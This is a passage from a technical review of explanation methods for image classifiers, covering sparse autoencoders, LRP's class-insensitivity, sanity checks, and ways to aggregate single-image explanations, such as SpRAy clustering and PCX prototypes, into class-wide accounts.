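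This repair goes furthest beyond a single image. Maps from different photographs are hard to compare directly because birds appear in different poses, so Kondapaneni and colleagues describe each merged map by its similarity to the original channel maps, then cluster these descriptions across all the photographs of a species. They found at most seven clusters per species, one or two of which matched the experts' features well, such as the Cedar Waxwing's yellow belly. A cluster indicates that a feature recurs across the class, but not how much the class score depends on it. The comparison also relies on a weaker version of the original assumption, that channels keep roughly the same meanings from one photograph to the next.

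### Sparse autoencoders

None of these repairs looks for more concepts than the layer has channels, which is what superposition strictly requires. A sparse autoencoder does. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

$$a \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is a direction, called a feature, and $f_i \geq 0$ is its strength. Training minimises the error of the approximation while keeping most strengths at zero. In a convolutional network, $a$ can be the list of channel activations at one position, and in a vision transformer, the activations for one image patch.

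Attribution then works on features instead of channels. If $g$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations, feature $i$ contributes about $f_i\,(d_i^{\top} g)$. The part of $a$ that the autoencoder did not reproduce also contributes. If the dictionary contains the directions of A and B, activations of 4 and 4 can be decomposed into one unit of each, with the correct contributions of +2 and −2.

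But training may not find those directions. A common version of the autoencoder penalises the sum of the strengths and fixes every direction at length 1. Representing A and B separately gives a penalty of 3.16 + 3.16 = 6.32, while one direction that covers both gives 5.66. If A and B often occur together, the autoencoder may learn a single combined feature, which contributes 0 to the class and hides both concepts.

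A practical check is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random starting point and see whether the same features return. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Llama is a language model, so the percentage may not hold for image classifiers.

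Stability also depends on how many features may be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with a limit of 64, about 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single training run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency. An investigator could therefore flag features that are likely to be unstable without training the autoencoder several times.

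The features that reappear across runs seem to matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Removing an unstable feature usually had little effect. Groups of unstable features covered similar subspaces in different runs, even though the individual directions changed.

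In the example with A and B, many pairs of directions can reproduce the activations 4 and 4 exactly, and the contributions of every pair add up to 0. But the individual contributions depend on the pair, so two equally accurate autoencoders could explain the same image differently. It is therefore safer to report the total for a reproducible subspace than the contribution of an unstable feature within it.

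A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from many images, usually of many classes, so a feature has the same direction wherever it appears. We can therefore compare predictions feature by feature. But the strengths $f_i$ and the gradient $g$ come from one image, so they explain only that image's class score.

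## Explaining a prediction of a class and explaining the class

Every attribution described so far starts from the score of a chosen class, so it is tempting to call the result an explanation of the class. That phrase can mean three different things:

- A **map computed for a class score** takes that score as its starting point. This describes the calculation and guarantees nothing about the result, which could look the same for every class.
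- A **class-discriminative map** changes when we choose a different class for the same image.
- A **class-wide explanation** is an account of what the model relies on across the images of a class, including how often and in what combinations.

For a photograph of a zebra next to an elephant, the "zebra" and "elephant" maps start from different class scores, but they are class-discriminative only if each highlights its own animal and not the other. Even then, the maps don't show how the network recognises zebras in other photographs, where it might sometimes rely on the grass.

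Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, call an explanation of one prediction "local" and an explanation of a class of predictions "global". A local explanation might show a doctor why a model gave one patient a diagnosis, and a global one might show why it generally gives that diagnosis to a group of patients. They point out that averaging pixel scores over many pictures does not produce a global explanation, because the same pixel may show an ear in one photograph and sky in the next.

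### Which images count as the class

A class-wide explanation also depends on which images we include. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs labelled "cat". The network classifies 90 of them as cats and also misclassifies 20 dogs as cats.

| Images | Number | What an explanation would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "cat" | 100 | How the network responds to cats, including those it misses |
| Predicted "cat" | 110 | What leads the network to answer "cat", rightly or wrongly |
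| Both labelled and predicted "cat" | 90 | How the network succeeds in recognising cats |
| All images | The whole test set | What raises or lowers the "cat" score, even for a car |

The explanation can depend on which set is used. In the 90 correct photographs, the network might appear to rely on ears, whiskers and fur together, while the 20 dogs might show that pointed ears are enough for the prediction. When Schrouff and colleagues tested their method, they used only correctly classified images, to separate the model's errors from the method's. That makes sense for testing a method, but someone looking for faults in a network would be discarding the most useful images.

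The last row matters because a classifier predicts the class with the highest score. A network can predict "cat" for an image with a low "cat" score if all the other scores are lower.

### LRP maps that ignore the class

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that LRP maps often do not depend on the class being explained. They explained ImageNet photographs on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using the $z^+$ rule in every layer above the first. For each photograph, they drew one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top 100. The four maps were almost identical. On VGG-16, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each showed both animals.

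Gu and colleagues attributed the problem to the ReLUs and max-pooling layers. Only active units and those selected by max-pooling can receive relevance, and these units are the same whichever class is explained. But the basic LRP rule sends relevance through the same units, and its maps change with the class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, rejected this explanation and traced the problem to the $z^+$ rule.

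Under the $z^+$ rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in shares that are never negative and add up to 1. The shares come from the forward pass, so for a given image they are the same whichever class is being explained. Passing relevance through many layers mixes it until the result hardly depends on that class.

The effect appears in a network with two units per layer, where each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other unit in the layer below. Class A starts with all its relevance on the left unit, and class B starts with all of it on the right. For comparison, the last two columns use shares of 150% and −50%, which the basic rule allows.

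| Layers passed | A, $z^+$ rule | B, $z^+$ rule | A, negative shares | B, negative shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.5 and −0.5 | −0.5 and 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 | 2.5 and −1.5 | −1.5 and 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.504 and 0.496 | 0.496 and 0.504 | 4.5 and −3.5 | −3.5 and 4.5 |

After three layers of the $z^+$ rule, the two classes are almost indistinguishable. Including negative shares keeps the classes distinct, but the values grow at every step, which produces noise in a deep network. Sixt and colleagues found a similar trade-off with the alpha-beta rule. The common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ still lost the class information, while large enough multipliers preserved it but gave noisy maps.

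Sixt and colleagues proved that, except in some special cases, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into a multiple of the same pattern. The class can then change the strength of the map but not what it highlights.

They also measured the effect on 200 ImageNet photographs by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The rules that lose the class scored very close to 1, and the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In another test, they started from random relevance instead of a class score. Even in a network with only six layers, two random starting points led to almost exactly the same pattern under the $z^+$ rule.

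Grad-CAM and gAP avoid this problem because they use ordinary gradients. CRP is more likely to have it, because its published experiments used the $z^+$ rule in almost all convolutional layers and the epsilon rule in the layers above them. Sixt and colleagues tested a similar mixture. On VGG-16, the starting relevance could change how bright each region was but not which details stood out within it. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the mixture did not solve the problem.

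In VGG-16, CRP's channel scores at the last convolutional layer can depend on the class, because relevance reaches that layer before the $z^+$ rule has acted on it. For example, the "button" channels switched sign between "remote control" and "laptop". In layers closer to the input, the scores and the pixel maps become less specific. Two channels that are relevant at the same place may get similar pixel maps even if they respond to different things there.

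Gu and colleagues found an extreme case of this among single units. They drew LRP maps for eight units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, using a photograph that the network classified as a toyshop. All eight maps looked nearly the same, although the units responded to different toy animals. CRP's channel maps can differ more, because a channel's relevance enters only at the positions where the channel was relevant. In the woodpecker photograph, for example, the maps for dots and for the red spot covered different parts of the bird, although the fine detail within each part is less reliable.

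### Subtracting the evidence for other classes

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which uses the same starting values as Relevance-CAM to cancel the evidence that classes share. From the target's map $R$ it subtracts $R_{\text{dual}}$, a map for all the other classes with equal weight, and it keeps the positive part:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}).$$

A second version of contrastive LRP builds $R_{\text{dual}}$ by reversing the signs of the target's weights in the last layer, so it also works for a unit inside the network. With this version, the eight toyshop maps became distinct from one another, and three of them highlighted the lion, the gorilla and the monkey.

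The contrastive maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" also separated the animals, even in a photograph of two mixed herds. The numerical results are harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues covered a 9 × 9-pixel patch of the image at each map's brightest point and measured how far the output for the correct class fell. On VGG-16, it fell by 0.371 for LRP, 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions, and 0.448 for guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation therefore did best, although Gu and colleagues describe it as insensitive to the class. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a method can do well on this test by finding that object, even if it ignores the class.

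Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, objected to subtracting every other class equally. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, "elephant" is the class to subtract, but among 1,000 classes it gets only 1/999 of the penalty. Their method weights each class by its probability instead. If $\hat{y}_t$ is the probability of the target and $\hat{y}_n$ that of another class, the starting relevance is

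$$R_t = \hat{y}_t(1 - \hat{y}_t), \qquad R_n = -\hat{y}_t\,\hat{y}_n.$$

Suppose the network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.6, "elephant" 0.3 and all other classes together 0.1. The starting values are 0.24 for "zebra", −0.18 for "elephant" and −0.06 for the rest, so "elephant" accounts for three quarters of the negative total. These values are the gradient of the "zebra" probability with respect to the class scores. Cai's formula for the Grad-CAM map of a probability contains the same weights.

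Iwana and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they explained the second most probable class, which often belongs to a less prominent object, and covered the brightest point of its map with a patch. With ordinary LRP, this raised the probability of the class, which suggests that the brightest point lay on the main object. Covering the point chosen by softmax-gradient LRP lowered the probability most at every patch size, followed by contrastive LRP. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation, did worse than both, although it had been slightly ahead for the correct class with larger patches.

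Softmax-gradient LRP did poorly when the object filled the whole picture or was a minor part of the scene, such as chocolate sauce on a plate of food. In the second case, the penalties for the more prominent objects outweighed the target's relevance.

Sixt and colleagues argue that subtraction doesn't fix the underlying problem. In the two-unit example, subtracting class B's relevance from class A's after three layers gives 0.008 and −0.008. The signs are right, so a rescaled map would point to the correct unit, but it would be based on a tiny remainder of the original relevance. The zebra maps show that such a remainder can locate an animal, but they are weaker evidence that it identifies which of the animal's details the network used.

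### Randomising the network

Randomising a network's weights, the test that Relevance-CAM passed, can also expose maps that ignore the class. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), randomising the weights from the output layer down. They also introduced a label test, in which they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network learns no real connection between images and classes, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

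Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that had made these two methods look completely unchanged in the early layers, but guided backpropagation still failed when only the last layer was random.

Gradient times input still gave convincing outlines after randomisation, but the signs of its pixel values became unrelated to the original ones almost at once. A viewer who saw only the size of each value would have missed the change. The same applies to pixel maps from the basic LRP rule, because they equal gradient times input in a ReLU network.

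The parameter test can show that a map does not depend on the class, because an ordinary classifier has separate weights for each class only in its last layer. If randomizing those weights leaves the map unchanged, the map cannot depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues found that LRP with the $z^+$ rule failed the test in this way. Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the learned weights.

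In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, defended methods that score badly on the parameter test. They found that this test disagreed with tests that cover parts of the image. When they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the parameter test, the order was roughly reversed.

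They gave two reasons for the disagreement. One is that noise improves a method's score on the test. Researchers usually measure how similar a method's maps are before and after randomisation, and lower similarity counts as better, so a method that drew unrelated random dots each time would score very well. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives methods based on them an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the network.

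The other reason is that randomising the upper layers doesn't change everything. If the lower layers barely respond to an empty lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do, and a good map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of activations, one three times as strong as the other, connect to a unit through random weights. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 10% of the time. Shortcut connections in a ResNet preserve even more. After Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the old ones.

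The choice of images also affects the test's result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the parameter test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. This limit is reasonable, and it undermines any claim that gradient methods are better than LRP merely because their maps change more. The criticism of the $z^+$ rule still stands, though, because Sixt and colleagues compare the maps for two classes without randomising the network, and their proof does not use similarity scores. A lake should stay dark in both maps, but that cannot explain why a cat and a dog in the same photograph should get the same map.

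*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argued that maps from modified propagation rules do reflect the key image information that a network uses. This is compatible with Sixt and colleagues' result, because a map can show what information the network uses without showing which class that information supports. Researchers still use the parameter test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a new image classifier.

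### The single-image objection

Kowal and colleagues are too broad in describing CAM methods and LRP as insensitive to changes in the model, since Grad-CAM passed both of Adebayo's tests and the behaviour of LRP depends on the rule. They separately object to gAP and CRP because these methods "do not yield interpretation for an entire class, just single images". This objection would apply even to a perfectly class-discriminative map.

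They state it in a single sentence and do not argue for it. The reasoning behind it could run as follows:

1. gAP and CRP calculate every quantity for one image.
2. A claim about how a model recognises a class concerns many images.
3. In a nonlinear network, the same channel can contribute differently from image to image, and even change sign.
4. The result for one image comes with no rule for combining it with the results for others.

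Therefore, an explanation of one image does not explain the class.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which a small network can illustrate. Let $a$ be the brightness of the left half of an image and $b$ the brightness of the right half. The network scores the class "lit from one side" as $|a - b|$, which it can compute with two ReLU units as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$.

| Image | $a$ and $b$ | Score | Gradients | Contributions |
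|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit from the left | 3 and 1 | 2 | 1 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
| Lit from the right | 1 and 3 | 2 | −1 and 1 | −1 and 3 |
| Average of the two | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Each explanation is correct for its own image but does not describe the class. Anyone who saw only the first image would conclude that light on the left supports the class and light on the right counts against it, but the second image shows the opposite.

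Averaging the explanations makes things worse, because contributions of 1 and 1 suggest that light on either side raises the score, when the network actually uses the difference between the sides. A network that computed $(a + b)/2$ would also give both images a score of 2, with average contributions of 1 and 1. We therefore can't use the averages to distinguish the two networks, even though an image with a brightness of 3 on both sides scores 0 on the first and 3 on the second. Clustering the explanations instead would at least keep the two opposite patterns separate.

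### How far the objection holds

Step 3 does not apply fully to every layer. In a network such as ResNet-50, average pooling and one layer of class weights follow the last convolutional layer, so the gradient of a class score with respect to a channel is the same for every image. One run of gAP therefore gives weights that hold for the whole class. Interpretable Basis Decomposition relied on this to describe "shoe shop" once for all images.

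Global max pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in each channel, is similar. The class weights are again fixed, but *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* (2019) points out that only the position of the maximum contributes to the score. That position can change from one image to the next.

In the brightness network, whether average contributions are informative depends on the layer. Its two ReLU units act as the last layer, and each always has a weight of 1. The unit for "left side brighter" contributes 2 to the first image and 0 to the second, and the unit for "right side brighter" does the reverse. Their average contributions are again 1 and 1, but here the averages correctly show that each pattern supplies half of the score. They still don't show that the two patterns never occur together.

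Fixed weights also don't indicate how often a channel is active. Suppose a channel for collars has a weight of 5 but is active in only 1% of cat photographs, with an average activation of 2 when it is. It adds 0.1 to the average "cat" score. A channel for fur with a weight of 1 and the same average activation when active, but active in 90% of the photographs, adds 1.8. Ranking the channels by weight alone would wrongly put collars above fur. Fixed weights therefore weaken step 3 for one layer, but a class-wide explanation still needs many images.

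Relevance Maximization is an exception to step 1 because it searches a whole dataset and can show which classes use a channel. Achtibat and colleagues call their approach "glocal", a blend of "global" and "local".

The reference images selected by Relevance Maximization are evidence of what a channel can contribute to a class, but not of how often it does. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, and a channel that mattered in only eight of them could fill a set of eight reference images just as well as a channel that mattered in all 50. Each set also covers only one channel, so the sets do not show which channels work together.

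One image can settle some claims about a class, so step 2 is too strong as it stands. For example, a single reliable counterexample refutes the claim that a network never relies on a watermark to recognise a safe. One image can also show that a strategy exists, but not that it is typical or that there are no others.

Step 4 is true, but it shows only that a rule for combining images is missing, and a researcher can supply one. Such a rule is easier to supply for channels than for pixels, because channel 7 is the same filter in every photograph, while a given pixel has no fixed meaning. A poorly chosen rule can still mislead, as the brightness example shows.

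These points leave a narrower objection, which is that a single result from gAP or CRP does not explain a whole class. A collection of results might still provide the material for a class-wide explanation. Achtibat and colleagues would probably accept this objection, since they present CRP as a way of explaining "individual predictions".

### Explanations that hold for every input

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that whether explaining a whole model is harder than explaining one of its decisions depends on the model and on the kind of explanation. Unlike Schrouff and colleagues, they use "global" for an explanation that holds for every possible input, whatever its class.

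They study classifiers that take $n$ yes-or-no features and return yes or no. A set of features $S$ is a local sufficient reason for an input $x$ if keeping those features fixed guarantees the same answer, whatever happens to the rest:

$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z.$$

Here $x_S$ are the values of $x$ for the features in $S$, and $z_{\bar{S}}$ are the values of $z$ for all the other features. A global sufficient reason is a set $S$ for which this condition also holds for every $x$.

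Suppose a classifier labels an image "cat" if it has stripes or pointed ears, and "not a cat" otherwise. For an image with both features, either one alone is a sufficient reason for the label "cat". For an image with neither, only the absence of both guarantees the label "not a cat". The global sufficient reason must work for all images, so it contains both features.

Bassan and colleagues compared the difficulty of finding the smallest sufficient reason:

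| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision diagram, a generalised decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network with ReLUs | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows moderately with the number of features. Computer scientists believe that NP-complete and coNP-complete problems can take exponentially longer in the worst case, and that $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems are even harder.

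For a linear classifier, a single prediction is easier to explain than a class, because the input's values and the weights give each feature's exact contribution. The opposite is true for a neural network. One input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, and even checking one candidate is coNP-complete. But Bassan and colleagues proved that there is only one minimal global reason, so an algorithm can find it by testing each feature once.

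Whether explaining all inputs is harder than explaining one depends on the question. In a neural network, deciding whether one feature is necessary takes polynomial time for a single input but is coNP-complete for all inputs. Counting how often a set of features preserves the prediction is equally hard in both cases.

gAP and CRP still need only a few backward passes to compute a heat map, because they offer no such guarantee. A global sufficient reason would also explain a class of images poorly, because it must include every feature that is necessary for even one possible input. For an image classifier, that could easily be nearly every pixel. Counting comes closest to measuring how often a model relies on something, but Bassan and colleagues' version weights every combination of feature values equally, and almost all of those combinations look nothing like a photograph.

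## Combining many single-image explanations into an account of a class

One way to try to explain a class is to explain many of its images and combine the results. The simplest method is to look through the heat maps one at a time. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) object in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that this is too laborious for datasets with thousands or millions of images, and that the result depends on how observant and knowledgeable the investigator is. Averaging, counting and clustering take less work, but each loses some of the information in the individual explanations.

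### Averaging pixels and channels

An average of pixel maps rarely describes a class, because objects appear in different places in different images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied LRP to a neural network that recognised ships. The most relevant part was the wheelhouse for some ships and the sails or the bow for others. The average map was brightest at the centre of the image, roughly where photographers put ships, and did not show which parts the network used.

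Averaging works better when the evidence always occurs in the same place. Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small image patches instead of learning layers of filters. The average map for boats was brightest along the bottom, where the water is. For horses it was brightest at the bottom and bottom left, where many of the horse photographs have a copyright tag.

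Channel scores do not have this alignment problem, because a channel uses the same filter on every image. If $c_k(x)$ is the contribution of channel $k$ to the class score of image $x$, the mean contribution over $n$ images is

$$\bar{c}_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} c_k(x).$$

Both gAP and CRP supply the numbers to average. But the mean does not show how the channels combine. Suppose every image of two classes, X and Y, has a class score of 2, and all of it comes from channels A and B:

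| Class | Half of the images | The other half | Mean contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 from A, 0 from B | 0 from A, 2 from B | 1 from A, 1 from B |
| Y | 1 from A, 1 from B | 1 from A, 1 from B | 1 from A, 1 from B |

The means are the same, although the model uses two strategies for class X and one for class Y. This difference matters if A responds to a watermark, because the model then relies entirely on the watermark for half the images of class X, while it also uses other evidence for every image of class Y.

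Reporting the standard deviation as well as the mean would distinguish these two classes, because the standard deviation of A's contribution is 1 in class X and 0 in class Y. But it would not show how many strategies there are. In a third class, A's contribution might vary smoothly from 0 to 2 while B supplies the rest. A and B would then have a correlation of −1, as they do in class X, but the images would not form two separate groups.

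Two other effects can distort the mean. An image with a class score of 20 counts ten times as much as one with a score of 2, unless the investigator first converts each image's contributions into shares. A channel that contributes 1 to half the images and −1 to the rest has a mean of zero, so it seems irrelevant even though it affects every image.

### Counting the channels that recur

Counting records how often something happens, which a mean does not. *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition* counts gAP results to find which surroundings a network associates with a class. The researchers used PASCAL VOC photographs in which people had outlined the background as well as the objects. They ran gAP down to the fourth of VGG-16's five stages, reduced each selected channel's map to its strongest area, and gave that area the label of the outlined region it overlapped most. They then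 counted the labels for each class.

Apart from the object itself, the most frequent labels were tree, sky and grass for birds; water, sky and building for boats; and track, ground and building for trains. The researchers concluded that context is critical for recognition, but the counts support only the weaker conclusion that channels which contributed to these classes were often active on the background. Sky fills much of many bird photographs, so even a map placed at random would often get the label "sky". Comparing the counts with the area that each region covers would show whether the maps fall on sky more often than its area alone would predict.

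The same study counted how exclusively each channel serves one class. For each class $c$, let $N_c$ be the number of times a channel ranked among the top three contributors in the decompositions of that class's validation images. The channel's discriminative degree is

$$D = \frac{\max_c N_c}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} N_c},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. If a channel reaches the top three for only one class, $D$ is 1. If it does so equally often for every class, $D$ is $1/C$, which is 0.05 for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and 0.001 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

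The degree was low in the early layers of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and much higher in the late layers. Many classes therefore share the early channels, which respond to simple patterns, while late channels are more specialised. In the late layers, ResNet-50 had the highest degree, followed by VGG-16 and AlexNet. The researchers suggest that this specialisation helps ResNet-50 confuse fewer classes. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three networks, which differ in many other ways.

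The discriminative degree describes a channel and is little help in explaining how the network recognises a class. A channel has a degree of 1 whether it reached the top three for one cat photograph or for all of them, as long as it did so for no other class. Dividing $N_c$ by the number of images in the class would show how often the channel reaches the top three for that class. It would also correct for unequal class sizes, which matters in PASCAL VOC because people appear in far more of its photographs than any other class.

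Counting how often each channel is the top contributor also discards the size of each contribution and doesn't show which channels contribute together. For example, channel A might be the top contributor in half the images of class X, with no contribution from channel B, and B in the other half, with none from A. In class Y, A and B might tie for the top contribution in every image. If ties were broken at random, each channel would be counted in about half the images of both classes. Counting pairs of channels that contribute together would distinguish the classes, since A and B do so in every image of class Y and in none of class X, but a layer with 512 channels has 130,816 pairs to count.

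### Grouping heat maps with Spectral Relevance Analysis

Clustering keeps each image's explanation whole and puts similar ones together. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the LRP heat maps of a class. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each map to a small grid, such as 20 × 20 cells, by adding up the relevance within each cell.
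3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues used about $\log n$ neighbours for $n$ images.
4. Use the links to estimate how many groups there are, and assign each map to a group.
5. Look at examples from each group to see what the images have in common.

The fourth step uses a matrix $W$, in which $w_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, $D$, has each map's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is $L = D - W$. It has as many zero eigenvalues as there are groups of maps with no links between them.

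For example, suppose there are six maps in two groups of three, with links only inside each group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. If one link joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second, called an eigengap, still suggests two groups. Real heat maps seldom form completely separate groups, so SpRAy uses eigengaps rather than zeros. In practice, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, which allowed them to compare classes of different sizes.

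For the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, the Fisher vector classifier had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies:

- a horse and its rider
- the copyright tag in upright photographs
- the copyright tag in wide photographs
- hurdles and other signs of a riding competition

About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. Removing it from one of them stopped the classifier from recognising a horse, and pasting it into a picture of a sports car changed the classifier's answer to "horse". Across all the test photographs of horses, the classifier recognised a considerably larger share of those with a tag than of those without one. This last comparison is the most useful for a claim about the class because it covers many images.

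The neural network in the same study didn't rely on the tag, and its horse maps formed one main group. Yet the two models had nearly the same average precision for horses, 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. Clustering the photographs instead of the maps didn't reveal the tag either, because the photographs grouped by colour and layout.

SpRAy found a fault in how the network recognised aeroplanes. The network needs square images, so the researchers had filled the space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as evidence. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Researchers had previously inspected the heat maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this.

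But SpRAy groups heat maps by where the relevance is, which does not always show what the evidence is. It split the copyright tag between two clusters, probably because upright and wide photographs put the tag in different parts of the resized map. It could also make the opposite error. If a network recognised some horses by ear shape and others by coat colour, and both features were near the centre, SpRAy could put all the images in one cluster.

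Rare strategies are also hard to separate from the others because their maps must link to maps from other groups. With 150 images, $\log n$ is about 5, so each map is linked to its five nearest neighbours. If only three images use a strategy, each of their maps has just two others in its group to link to, so at least three of its five links must go to maps of images that use other strategies.

Later work found similar limits in practice. Anders and colleagues noted that researchers had mostly used SpRAy on datasets of only hundreds of images, and that it still required considerable manual work. They extended it to ImageNet, where they used it to find classes with misleading clues. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to label which images contained such a clue, because many methods for correcting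 a network need these labels. They tested those methods with both the true labels and SpRAy's, and concluded that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or when very few images lack the clue. Even so, they knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand.

### Prototypes built from channel scores

Clustering channel scores instead of pixel maps avoids the dependence on location. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, do this with Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). For every training image of a class, PCX makes a list $\nu$ of the relevance of each channel in one layer. Dividing each list by the sum of its absolute values turns the scores into shares, so that images with high class scores do not dominate. PCX then describes the lists for a class as a mixture of several bell-shaped clouds:

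$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

Each cloud is a Gaussian distribution. Its centre $\mu_i$ is a prototype, a typical combination of channel relevances. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ describes how these relevances vary together around it, and the weight $\lambda_i$ is the estimated share of the class that belongs to the cloud. PCX illustrates each prototype with the training images closest to it, and CRP maps show where its main channels are relevant.

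This solves the problem with classes X and Y. With two clouds, PCX would give class X the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a weight of one half. Class Y would need only the prototype (0.5, 0.5). The weights show how often each strategy occurs and the prototypes show which channels work together, so PCX provides both kinds of information that a class-wide explanation needs.

On ImageNet, the prototypes for "hen" separated brown, white and black birds, and those for "ice bear" separated bears on ice, in water and against a grey background. Other prototypes revealed errors in the data, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car". The most characteristic channel for "carton" responded to a faint Chinese watermark across the whole image. When the researchers increased the number of prototypes, a separate cluster of carton photographs got its own prototype. These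 photographs showed cats sitting in boxes, and the network used the cats as evidence for "carton".

PCX can also compare a new image with the prototypes of its predicted class by calculating $\nu - \mu_i$, the difference between the image's channel relevances and those of prototype $i$. In one flamingo image, the water channel had more relevance than usual and the red channel had less. This comparison shows whether the combination of relevant channels is normal for the class, which a list of those channels does not show.

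Dreyer and colleagues tested whether the clouds separate known groups. They took eight ImageNet classes from the same family, such as snakes or terriers, treated each class as a strategy, and computed eight prototypes. They then measured how often PCX assigned other images to the right group, which they call coverage. Guessing would give 12.5%. The results below are averages over several layers:

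| Scores used for clustering | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 56.4% | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| Activation times gradient | 56.2% | 66.3% | 50.8% |
| LRP, $z^+$ rule in convolutional layers | 42.3% | 56.5% | 50.2% |
| Average activation | 24.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |

Relevance worked much better than activation. Part of this advantage may come from the test itself, because relevance depends on the class being explained and the task is to tell classes apart. The $z^+$ rule loses information about the class and, as expected, did worse than the epsilon rule on all three networks. Activation times gradient, the score gAP calculates, was almost as good as the epsilon rule on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. These are ReLU networks, in which the two scores are nearly equal. The gap was large on EfficientNet-B0, which uses a different activation function. For many older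 networks, gAP's scores should therefore be about as suitable for clustering as CRP's.

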